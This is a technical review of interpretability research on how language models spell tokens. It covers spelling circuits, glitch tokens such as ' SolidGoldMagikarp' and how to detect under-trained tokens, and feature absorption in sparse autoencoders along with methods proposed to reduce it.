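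where P′ is the slope of that probability with respect to the activation. They did this for 1,000 tokens and kept a neuron for a given letter position if it ranked in the top 1 percent for at least three quarters of the tokens.

Most of these neurons were in the middle of the network, which loosely matches the location of the jump, or near its end. Those for the first letter tended to be in the middle, and those for later letters near the end. The first letter also had the most neurons, many of which played no such role for other positions. Hiraoka and Inui infer that models start spelling a token with general mechanisms and rely on more specialised neurons for later letters.

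The method selects only neurons that rank highly for three quarters of all tokens, so it cannot locate where the model stores its spellings. It would exclude a neuron that stores the spelling of "token", or of a few hundred words. The neurons it selects are more likely to handle things that every spelling needs, such as recognising the format or favouring single letters as output.

To test causation, the researchers switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each position in Llama 3, which has more than 450,000 neurons. Accuracy fell modestly for the first two letters and more from the third letter on. This shows that the neurons matter, but the paper reports no comparison with 100 random neurons or 100 neurons that are influential in another task, so it is unclear whether the damage is specific to spelling.

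Finally, for 1,000 correctly spelled tokens, they averaged how strongly the target token, the colon and the written letters attend to the target token in each layer. In Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, attention to the target peaked in the same layer as the jump. Amber was again the exception and attended less to the target overall, which Hiraoka and Inui tentatively link to the lack of letters in its embeddings.

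This is the paper's best evidence that the jump involves fetching something from the target token. It fits the second explanation of the jump at least as well as it fits the idea that late layers reconstruct the spelling themselves. But averaging over all heads hides which ones carry letters, and a large attention weight doesn't show what information moved.

### Misspellings that sound right

Any account of spelling also has to explain errors like NICKSON for " Nixon". The letters c, k and s spell the sound of the x, but none of them is in "Nixon", so partial knowledge of which letters the token contains would not produce this error.

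Watkins lists 20 errors from the batch of 500 as phonetically plausible but calls the category fuzzy. Some are convincing, such as MEMORI for "Memory" and COURAGIOUS for " courageous". Four of the 20 only drop one of a pair of double letters, as in MOHAMED and EMITING, and a model that loses track of its position in the word could make that mistake without any information about sound. Some sound-alikes may also arise because the model completes likely letter sequences, which often produces something pronounceable. For example, N-I-C-K is a familiar start to a name and S-O-N a familiar end.

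Watkins and Bloom conjecture that embeddings contain directions for speech sounds and that models use these directions to spell. Later work supports the first claim. McLaughlin and colleagues used a linear probe to find a word's sounds in its Llama 3.2 embedding. The probe was right for about 96 percent of single-token words, compared with 42 percent for random embeddings. This comparison does not establish that the probe detects sound, because English spelling predicts pronunciation fairly well, so a probe that detected only letters would also do well.

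The attention head that carries rhyme information is harder to explain by letters. Decoded with the logit lens, the head's output for "plush" favoured tokens that included the Arabic letter for "sh", and its output for "clean" favoured tokens that included a Hindi one pronounced "een". Each of these tokens shares a sound with the English word but no letters. With this head and two similar ones in layer 14 disabled, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token and instead built one from pieces, such as "l" and then "ush", with mixed success.

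Exceptions to the spelling rules, such as "hour" in Kim and Lee's test, provide the cleanest evidence. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested rhymes whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite". Linear probes had to tell 200 such pairs from 200 pairs that don't rhyme:

| Model | At the embedding | At 20% depth | At the last layer | At 20% depth, letters separated by slashes |
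|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 61.6 | 76.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 80.6 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 74.9 | 85.1 |

Random vectors scored about 50 percent. Rhyming pairs may still share more letters than other pairs (both "night" and "kite" contain an i and a t), so these scores may overstate how much the models represent sound. The last column shows that rhymes became easier to detect once the input showed the letters, especially in GPT-2, so the models can derive some information about sound from letters that ordinary tokens don't give them.

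The 2026 paper *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* sorts learned features of Llama 3.2 1B into 12 rhyme groups, such as "for", "or" and "more". But each of those words has its own feature, and any list of common words contains rhymes, so the groups don't show that the model represents what the words have in common.

The second half of the conjecture is untested, because nobody in these studies changed a sound direction and then asked the model to spell the word. McLaughlin and colleagues' vowel swap would be a good first test. If a model with the altered embedding of "leet" spelled it L-E-T, sound would be part of the spelling process. The model might not do so, because Kim and Lee's sound direction hardly affected answers to direct questions about sound. The misspellings also come from GPT-3, whereas the evidence on sound comes from other models.

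### What is missing from the circuit

The first gap is the route from the token to the written letter, which activation patching could trace. A researcher would run a model on "token : t" and replace the vector at the target token with the one for "tiger", one layer at a time. As long as this changes the next letter from o to i, the model has not yet moved the letter information out of the target's position. García-Carrasco and colleagues used this method to trace how GPT-2 produces acronyms, but Hiraoka and Inui did not run such a test for spelling.

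Knowing that entire route would still not explain how the model picks the right letter. In the GPT-2 acronym circuit, each capital is a separate token, so a head selects a letter by attending to its position. The letters of " cheese" all have to come from the same token position, so attending there doesn't determine whether the next letter should be an h or an s. Different heads might extract the first letter, the second letter and so on, or the MLPs might combine the token's identity with the letters already written.

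The model must also track its position in the word. In " cheese", an e can be followed by another e, an s or the end of the word, so the last letter written doesn't determine what comes next. The model could count the letters so far or match the whole written string against the token. A deliberate mistake in the prompt would distinguish these methods. After "c h e s", a model that counts should write the fifth letter, s, while a model that matches should continue with e. Prompts with an extra or missing letter could also show how the model determines that a word is finished.

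## How do models spell tokens they hardly saw in training?

Most tokens occur thousands of times in a model's training text, so the model can learn their spelling even from indirect clues. A few tokens hardly occur at all, so although the model has an embedding for each of them, it has had almost no chance to learn their spelling. When researchers asked GPT-3 to repeat or spell such tokens, it usually failed, and its replies were so odd that the tokens became known as glitch tokens.

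### How a token can be missing from the training text

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often from different text. BPE turns any string into a token if it is frequent enough in the tokenizer's text. If the developers then leave the pages with that string out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model never learns what it means. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) offered this as a possible, partial explanation for the odd tokens they found in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. One of these tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is a Reddit username. Many look like pieces of online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, which more carefully filtered training text might exclude.

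BPE also creates rare tokens even when the text stays the same. In the toy example with "newest" and "widest", the first merge creates "es" and the second merges all nine of its occurrences into "est", so "es" stays in the vocabulary but no longer occurs in the text. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on LessWrong, reports real cases of this from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The token " practitioner" occurs there 9,942 times, but " practition", an intermediate token that BPE merges into it, occurs only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and words with a stray break. The token " petertodd" occurs 29 times and " SolidGoldMagikarp" doesn't occur at all. Merging alone can make fragments like " practition" rare, and the post expresses doubt that developers excluded most glitch tokens from the training text.

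### The discovery in 2023

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident while grouping GPT embeddings by similarity and looking up the token nearest to the centre of each group. The same few strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and many of them lay very close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

Their list of the 50 tokens nearest to that average in GPT-J is good evidence that these tokens had little training. Thirteen of the 50 are single bytes, and the vocabulary numbers of these bytes show that they are exactly the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. They can therefore hardly have appeared in GPT-J's training data. These bytes are 0.0626 to 0.0640 from the average, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.0628 from it, while a typical GPT-J embedding is about 1.0 away.

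Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. This narrowed the search to a few thousand tokens, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them correctly. About 241 of these were fragments that it completed, such as "ysics", which it repeated as "physics". GPT-3 responded to the other 133 or so, about 0.3 percent of the vocabulary, by saying it couldn't hear, insulting the user or giving a different word. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" until OpenAI apparently fixed this in February 2023.

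Some wrong answers share letters with the token. GPT-3 turned "InstoreAndOnline" into "Institute" and "Instruction". GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", as Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Such tokens may have appeared in training often enough for the models to learn a few of their letters.

### Stable first letters

Although the prompts asked GPT-3 only to repeat a token, it often replied by spelling something out. The spellings varied between prompts and between runs, but those for the same token often started alike:

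| Token | Spellings by GPT-3 (hyphens left out) |
|---|---|
| " strutConnector" | CATERPOOL, CATONEY, CATS |
| " RandomRedditorWithNo" | SANMAKERE, SANKANDARA |
| "SpaceEngineers" | SINGURID, SINGUARD |
| " petertodd" | NUTSANDBALLS, NUTMAN |

Only "SpaceEngineers" starts with the right letter, so the stability is not a sign that GPT-3 had learned the spelling. Because a token's embedding is the same every time, it will tend to lead to the same first letters even if it contains no information about the right ones.

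Watkins later drew spelling trees for 124 glitch tokens. The most probable first letter was correct for 20 percent of the 67 tokens that consist only of letters, whereas GPT-3 spelled about 85 percent of ordinary tokens correctly from start to finish. Some of the correct first letters may be luck, because the most probable first letter was "i" in a quarter of all 124 trees, and roughly one in twelve of the purely alphabetic tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list starts with an "i".

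The other 57 tokens contain symbols or non-Latin characters, and their trees show what GPT-3 writes when a token has no Latin letters to spell. In 32 percent of these trees, one branch listed the alphabet starting from A. Others repeated A-Z or L-O.

A few trees seem to reflect a token's meaning instead of its spelling. " gmaxwell" is the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, and its tree has a very strong G-R-E-G branch. " Dragonbound" comes from a Japanese game about slaying monsters, and its tree includes D-E-V-I-L and D-E-M-O-N. If these aren't coincidences, GPT-3 had learned roughly what the tokens refer to without learning to spell them. But among 124 trees, a few apparent matches are likely to occur by chance. The " gmaxwell" match is more convincing because "Greg" is so specific.

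### How a spelling turns into a sentence

The best-known case is " petertodd", the username of a Bitcoin developer. When asked to repeat it, GPT-3 once spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" with hyphens between the letters.

Watkins explains this with the spelling tree. With the usual prompt, N is by far the most probable first letter, and the most probable path continues to N-A-T. With slightly different wording, N-O becomes as likely as N-A and usually leads to N-O-T. Up to that point, Watkins suggests, GPT-3 is predicting the letters of an unfamiliar name, and it spreads its probability over many spellings because it has learned so little about the token. But "N-O-T-" looks more like the start of a statement in hyphenated capitals than the start of a name, so GPT-3 begins to predict the next letter of a statement. Each letter it adds makes that reading more likely, an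 effect Watkins calls "context feedback".

The explanation requires only next-token prediction, and it fits the " Nixon" experiment, in which GPT-3 continued a statement that Watkins had begun. A direct test would keep the letters "N-O-T-H-I-N-G-" fixed and vary the token in the request before them. If the written letters cause the drift, changing the token should make little difference to what follows. *' petertodd''s last stand* reports that OpenAI withdrew all GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can run this test on the original model any more.

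Watkins's other remarks are much more speculative. Watkins suggests that some "avoidance pressure" makes GPT-3 avoid glitch tokens, as a prudish reader might spell out an obscene word instead of saying it. Watkins also suggests that each token has its own "atmosphere", which shows in the long texts Watkins produced with SpellGPT. Watkins chose among the branches by hand and warns of the risk of seeing patterns that aren't there.

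Watkins tried to measure how natural such a text was for GPT-3 by taking the geometric mean of its letter probabilities,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

This measure favours long sentences. Suppose the first three letters have a probability of 0.1 each and the next 40, which complete familiar words, have 0.95 each. The geometric mean is a high 0.81, but GPT-3 would write that text less than once in 7,000 attempts. A high score therefore doesn't show that the token makes the text likely.

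### How to find under-trained tokens

Asking a model to repeat its whole vocabulary is slow, and a failure to repeat a token can have many causes. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, first search the model's weights for signs of missing training, then use prompts only to check the tokens this search flags.

One indicator comes from the unembedding matrix, which gives token t the score h·uₜ, where h is the final vector and uₜ is the token's row. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next gets only these downward pushes, so the rows of all such tokens end up pointing in similar directions. Most vocabularies have some entries that are known to be unused, such as placeholders. Land and Bartolo average the rows of these entries to get a vector ū and measure how far each token's row is from it in direction:

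d(t) = 1 − (uₜ·ū) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖ū‖).

A small distance suggests that the model rarely saw the token in training. In the many models that have a separate table for input embeddings, a short input vector can suggest the same thing. Training text changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs, and a common training technique called weight decay steadily shrinks it the rest of the time. Vector length doesn't work as an indicator in every case. Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the odd tokens were the ones with the shortest vectors, but found that they were not.

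Land and Bartolo then take the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and test each one with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. If the model's probability for the token stays below 1 percent on every prompt, they count it as confirmed. They also compare their indicators with actual token counts for OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and find that the indicators pick out tokens that rarely occur. Confirmed tokens typically make up between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary, or roughly 130 to 1,300 tokens in one the size of Llama 3's.

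*From Where Words Come* (2026) applies the same tools to three models for writing code. In StarCoder2, 44 percent of the under-trained tokens are variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes this to a few large code collections that dominate the tokenizer's training text. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens are non-Latin words or characters.

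*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's behaviour to search for tokens that leave it most uncertain about what comes next. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy −Σ p log p of the model's predictions and uses the entropy's gradient to choose which tokens to try. On ten models, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods. But a model can be uncertain for other reasons, so the tokens it finds cause trouble but may not lack training.

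### Glitch tokens in current models

Recent models still have glitch tokens, but how many depends heavily on the definition. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, using tests from the same group's *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). They call a token a glitch if the model fails any of the three. Their counts allow a breakdown by the kind of failure, as a percentage of each vocabulary:

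| Model | Fails to repeat it | Repeats it but fails to spell it | Fails only to count its characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The totals here, between 12 and 17 percent, are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1 percent, but the two measure different things. Tang and colleagues require an exact match in a single reply, so a model fails if it completes a fragment, as ChatGPT did with "ysics". The vocabularies they tested also include pieces of characters that aren't readable text. Lack of training can't fully explain these failures, because the larger of the two Llama models fails on 28 percent fewer tokens, even though the two share a tokenizer and came from the same training effort at Meta.

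Even so, some of the failures look familiar. The Qwen3.8 glitch token "rastructure" is left over from building "Infrastructure", much as " practition" is left over from building " practitioner".

There is little evidence about the newest commercial models. Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as affected, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes strange replies to "see the below" with nothing below it, an incomplete prompt made of common tokens. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about an endless loop, which could have other causes. The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. When asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Its predecessor GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", as "Chanceability", getting only the middle wrong.

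### What these tokens reveal about learning to spell

A model that has never received a token as input can't have learned the token's letters from the text around it. Every account of how models learn spelling therefore predicts that such a model will fail to spell " SolidGoldMagikarp", whether the clues come from grammar, the tokenizer's splits or documents that spell words out, because a token missing from training comes with none of these clues. The failure does rule out the idea that models get spelling from the vocabulary list itself. A model can spell " practitioner" without having learned that " practition" is the same string minus its last two letters.

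Results from Tang and colleagues' repair method support this. The method leaves the model and the text unchanged but replaces a glitch token with other tokens that cover the same characters, choosing the replacement that works best in a set of trial prompts. On average, 85 percent of glitch tokens then passed all three tests, so most of the trouble came from how the model handled that one token, not from the string. Replacing glitch tokens with single characters, which gives the model the complete spelling, repaired only 48 to 54 percent in the three models tested. Many failures in this broad group therefore have little to do with missing letters.

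These results may be compatible with Kaushal and Mahowald's finding that letters are no harder to detect in GPT-J's rare tokens than in its frequent ones, because even those rare tokens are common compared with glitch tokens. For example, "behavior" without a leading space is among the last tenth of tokens that GPT-2's tokenizer learned, but it occurs 7,295 times in OpenWebText. GPT-J uses the same vocabulary and trained on a much larger collection of text. Both findings make sense if a model learns most of what it will ever learn about a token's letters from the first few dozen or few hundred occurrences.

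Glitch tokens are also too few to change such averages much. Even if all 133 of the strangest ones were among the rarest tenth of the vocabulary, they would make up less than 3 percent of that tenth. If the letter probes did no better than chance on them, accuracy for the tenth would fall by only about one percentage point. Detecting whether a letter occurs in a token is also much easier than spelling the token.

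It is unknown how many times a model must see a token in training to learn its spelling. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that in GPT-2, "ortunately", which appears 14 times in OpenWebText, behaved like a glitch token, while " volunte", which appears 34 times, did not. This is only a hint, since it compares two tokens and concerns odd behaviour in general rather than spelling.

Nobody seems to have measured how a model's ability to spell a token varies with how often that token occurs in its training text. Itzhak and Levy came closest. Their separate network spelled RoBERTa's frequent tokens better, but those tokens were also shorter. Sato and Sasano plotted letter-presence accuracy against the total amount of training text, not the count for each token. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) compares token frequencies with counting errors, and estimates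 those frequencies from an outside collection of a trillion words. This experiment would be fairly easy with OLMo, since its training text is public and Land and Bartolo have already worked with its token counts. It would involve prompting OLMo to spell each token and comparing tokens of equal length, including enough that occur between zero and a few hundred times to show how often a token must occur before the model can spell it.

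## Why do sparse autoencoders miss some words that start with a given letter?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, yet they often learn latents that respond to words starting with a particular letter. These latents unexpectedly miss some of those words. For example, a latent that responds to most words starting with s may stay inactive on " short", even though the model can name that word's first letter.

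First letters are a good test for SAEs because every token's spelling shows whether a first-letter latent should be active on it. For most concepts, nobody has a complete list of the tokens on which a latent should be active, so gaps are easy to overlook. A linear probe on the SAE's input vector shows whether the model has represented the letter there. If the probe detects the s in " short" but the latent for s is inactive, the problem is in the SAE, not the model.

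### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

An SAE's encoder turns a vector h from the model into a list of latent activations z, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or has a positive activation. Each latent detects the direction in its row of the encoder matrix and writes the direction in its column of the decoder matrix. Latents far outnumber the entries in h.

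The sparsity term in the training objective, λ‖z‖₁, is called the L1 penalty and equals the sum of the activations multiplied by the coefficient λ. The decoder columns are fixed at length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Some newer designs limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to the average over a batch. Researchers compare these designs by L0, the average number of active latents per token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

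### Why a gap lowers the penalty

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word " short" by a direction q, where s and q are perpendicular unit vectors. The vector for " short" is then s + q, because the word always starts with S. For simplicity, let the vector for any other word starting with S be just s.

Suppose one latent writes s and another writes q. On " short", both are active with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 (times λ). If the second latent instead writes the combined direction (s + q)/√2, which also has length one, it can reconstruct s + q perfectly by itself with an activation of √2. This reduces the penalty to √2, or about 1.41 (times λ).

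This works only if the first latent is inactive on " short", which can happen if its encoder direction is s − q instead of s. Its input is then s·(s − q) = 1 on other S words and (s + q)·(s − q) = 1 − 1 = 0 on " short". When active, the latent still writes s alone, the "starts with S" direction, but it now activates only on S words other than " short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They also proved that absorption pays at every stage. If δ is the share of the general direction that the specific latent has absorbed, the average penalty is

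p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability of "short" and p₁₀ that of any other S word. The penalty falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect, so absorption is cheaper at any positive price λ. Their proof lets the decoder column grow longer, which is why the cost for " short" falls to 1 and not to √2. With columns of length one the cost is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C²R*.

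Jin and colleagues also show that a TopK limit creates the same incentive without an L1 penalty. With absorption, one active latent represents " short" instead of two, so another latent can be active and reduce the error elsewhere.

### A model with four features

To test whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four features, each a perpendicular direction in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25 percent of the samples and the other three in 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents, trained on 100 million samples, recovered all four exactly.

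They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S", and changed nothing else. Feature 1 still occurred in 5 percent of samples. The latent for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 output the sum of both features' directions. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly. It had a latent for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain why the latent for feature 0 missed those samples.

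Real features also vary in strength. When the strength of feature 0 varied, the general latent stayed weakly active in some cases, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption:

| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Activation of general latent | Activation of specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
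| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

The specific latent can add the two directions only in a fixed proportion, so the general latent supplies the rest. Absorption was milder when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5 percent of its appearances, with the general latent's activation dropping from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a slightly larger set of features also showed clear absorption.

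### The word " short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues studied real vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on its residual stream. They trained a linear probe for each first letter and looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. In most cases, one or two latents stood out. But none of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in sparse SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall.

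Their main example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3. Latent 6510 responds to words starting with S and has an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on " short". Latent 1085 is active there instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on " short" as latent 6510 typically does on S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

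Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. Their prompt listed several words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of " short". They measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Switching off latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, so that switching it off took away only the rest of its contribution, the effect almost disappeared.

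The second test shows that the letter component of latent 1085 itself drives the answer, so the latent's effect doesn't come only from identifying the word, which a later layer could then use to look up the letter. Other latents may still identify the word, as may the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild, which the experimenters left in place. In GPT-J's embeddings, by contrast, subtracting a first-letter direction had little effect until the subtraction was large.

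Chanin and colleagues also tested the main first-letter latents by switching off the one for a word's real first letter and setting the one for a random other letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter, but some words switched completely and others not at all. Absorption could explain some of the words that didn't switch, because switching off the main latent has no effect where it is already inactive.

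### Telling absorption from splitting

A first letter can also be split harmlessly across several latents. In an SAE on layer 0, latent 7112 responds to tokens starting with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 to tokens starting with a capital L. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents each cover part of a general concept. Both latents are easy to find and label, so a researcher can use them together.

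Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only k latents. They count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, F1 rises by about 0.08 when the probe can use two latents instead of one, and by less than 0.01 for each latent after that.

Once they have the main latents for a letter, they look for tokens on which all of these latents are inactive but the linear probe is right. For each such token, they estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's answer. The token counts as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

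number of absorbed tokens / number of tokens the linear probe classifies correctly as starting with the letter.

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that a wide range of values would work equally well. The rate is deliberately conservative, leaving out tokens where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't be measured in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, because around layer 18 attention moves information about the first letter from the word to the position of the answer, and after that no latent at the word affects the result.

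Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied a lot between letters but showed no clear pattern by layer. It was higher in wider SAEs (those with more latents) and in sparser ones. Width probably matters because a wide SAE has room for separate latents for many more words, and each of these can absorb a first-letter feature.

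Recall can also be low without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs overall. But in standard ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents responded to only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the rest, because these SAEs had never learned a proper latent for the letter. A low absorption rate can therefore mean either that an SAE has good letter latents or that it has no proper ones to absorb from.

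### The SAEBench version

Most later work measures absorption with a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench* and ran on more than 200 SAEs. Their version drops the ablation test, so it works at every layer, and it includes partial absorption and cases with several absorbing latents. It considers how much of the probe's direction each latent writes. If M is the total from the main latents and A the total from the absorbing ones, the score for a token is

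A / (A + M).

Suppose the model's vector has a component of 10 along the probe direction, of which the main latents supply 2 and other latents supply 6. The score is then 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. If the main latents supplied the full 10, the score would be zero. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The formula can count accidental overlaps as absorption, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. Karvonen and colleagues define thresholds for how closely a latent must match the probe and how much it must contribute, but their published settings turn both off and allow any number of absorbing latents. Every other latent with a positive component along the probe direction therefore counts, while negative components are ignored. With dozens of active latents, accidental overlaps could add up. The score measures how much of the letter direction comes from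 outside the main latents, which includes more than cases like " short".

According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the benchmark also reports an "absorption fraction" for partial cases alongside its main absorption score. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same score.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, absorption got worse with width in every SAE design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

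### Changing how the autoencoder learns

Matryoshka SAEs are named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged 65,536 latents in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to rebuild the vector without the others. The first 6,144 had to do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and finally all of them. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

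‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖².

If the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the one for "short" is in the last, the first four reconstructions can't use the "short" latent. If the general latent were inactive on " short", all four would lack the information that the word starts with S. In a standard SAE, leaving the general latent inactive means one fewer active latent, but here the added reconstruction error outweighs that benefit. Two latents in the same group could still absorb each other's directions, since every reconstruction includes both or neither.

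Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty, called C²R, that takes a whole batch of tokens into account. For each latent and the latent with the most similar decoder direction, it adds up the lengths of their activation lists over the batch. To see why this helps, take 100 tokens that start with s, five of which are " short":

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the general latent | 1 on 100 tokens | 1 on 95 tokens |
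| Activations of the specific latent | 1 on 5 tokens | √2 on 5 tokens |
| L1 penalty | 100 + 5 = 105 | 95 + 5√2 ≈ 102.1 |
| Sum of lengths | √100 + √5 ≈ 12.2 | √95 + √10 ≈ 12.9 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, but the sum of lengths is lower without it. C²R also multiplies this sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, so unrelated latents add no penalty. In this example, the squared similarity is 0 for separate latents and 0.5 for absorbing ones. The mathematical guarantee depends on how often and how strongly the two features occur. Jin and colleagues found that its condition held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

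A third approach builds the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent below the top level a parent, and the latent can be active only if its parent is too. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", then "starts with S" must be active whenever the "short" latent is. During training, the method moves children that never activate to other parents. But a latent can have only one parent, and " short" is an S word, an adjective and a word about size. If the "short" latent ends up under "adjective", the tree doesn't stop it from absorbing the "starts with S" feature. Even under "starts with S", partial absorption is possible, because the parent only has to be weakly active.

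Matching pursuit, the method used in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. Cao and colleagues found that it produced more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, even though it seems suited to a hierarchy. A likely reason is that it first chooses the latent that explains the most. For " short", that is a latent with the combined direction, which leaves nothing for the "starts with S" latent to explain.

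The published comparisons are as follows:

| Method | Absorption | Reconstruction | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (Bussmann and colleagues) | 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK | Explains 70% of the variance, against 72% for BatchTopK | About 50% more training time |
| C²R (Jin and colleagues) | Lower than BatchTopK, higher than Matryoshka | About as good as BatchTopK | May suppress distinct concepts with similar directions |
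| Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues) | Similar to Matryoshka, lower in small SAEs | Better than TopK and Matryoshka | Many latents that never activate |
| Matching pursuit (Cao and colleagues) | Higher than TopK | Best of the four designs tested | Latents are harder to interpret |

The Matryoshka figures are for an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At that setting, the Matryoshka SAE also needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Jin and colleagues used the same layer and number of latents, and found that C²R also reduced absorption in two models with 8 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues worked on GPT-2 small, so the rows for the Tree SAE and matching pursuit are not directly comparable with the other two rows.

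The gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is too large to be noise, but smaller gaps could be. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six other SAEBench measures and found that most couldn't reliably separate variants of the same design, because the random seed used in training often affected scores more than the choice of variant did. Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. Its reliability is therefore less well established than that of the other measures. However, Jin and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with five seeds, and C²R kept its advantage.

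### Is absorption a flaw?

The SAE is arguably working as it should when its "starts with S" latent stays off for the word "short". The word always starts with s, so once the "short" latent (latent 1085) is active, the "starts with S" latent adds no information. The SAE still rebuilds the vector, and the direction that latent 1085 writes still includes the letter. The SAE was trained to describe each vector with as little activation as possible, and by that standard the description is better with the "starts with S" latent off.

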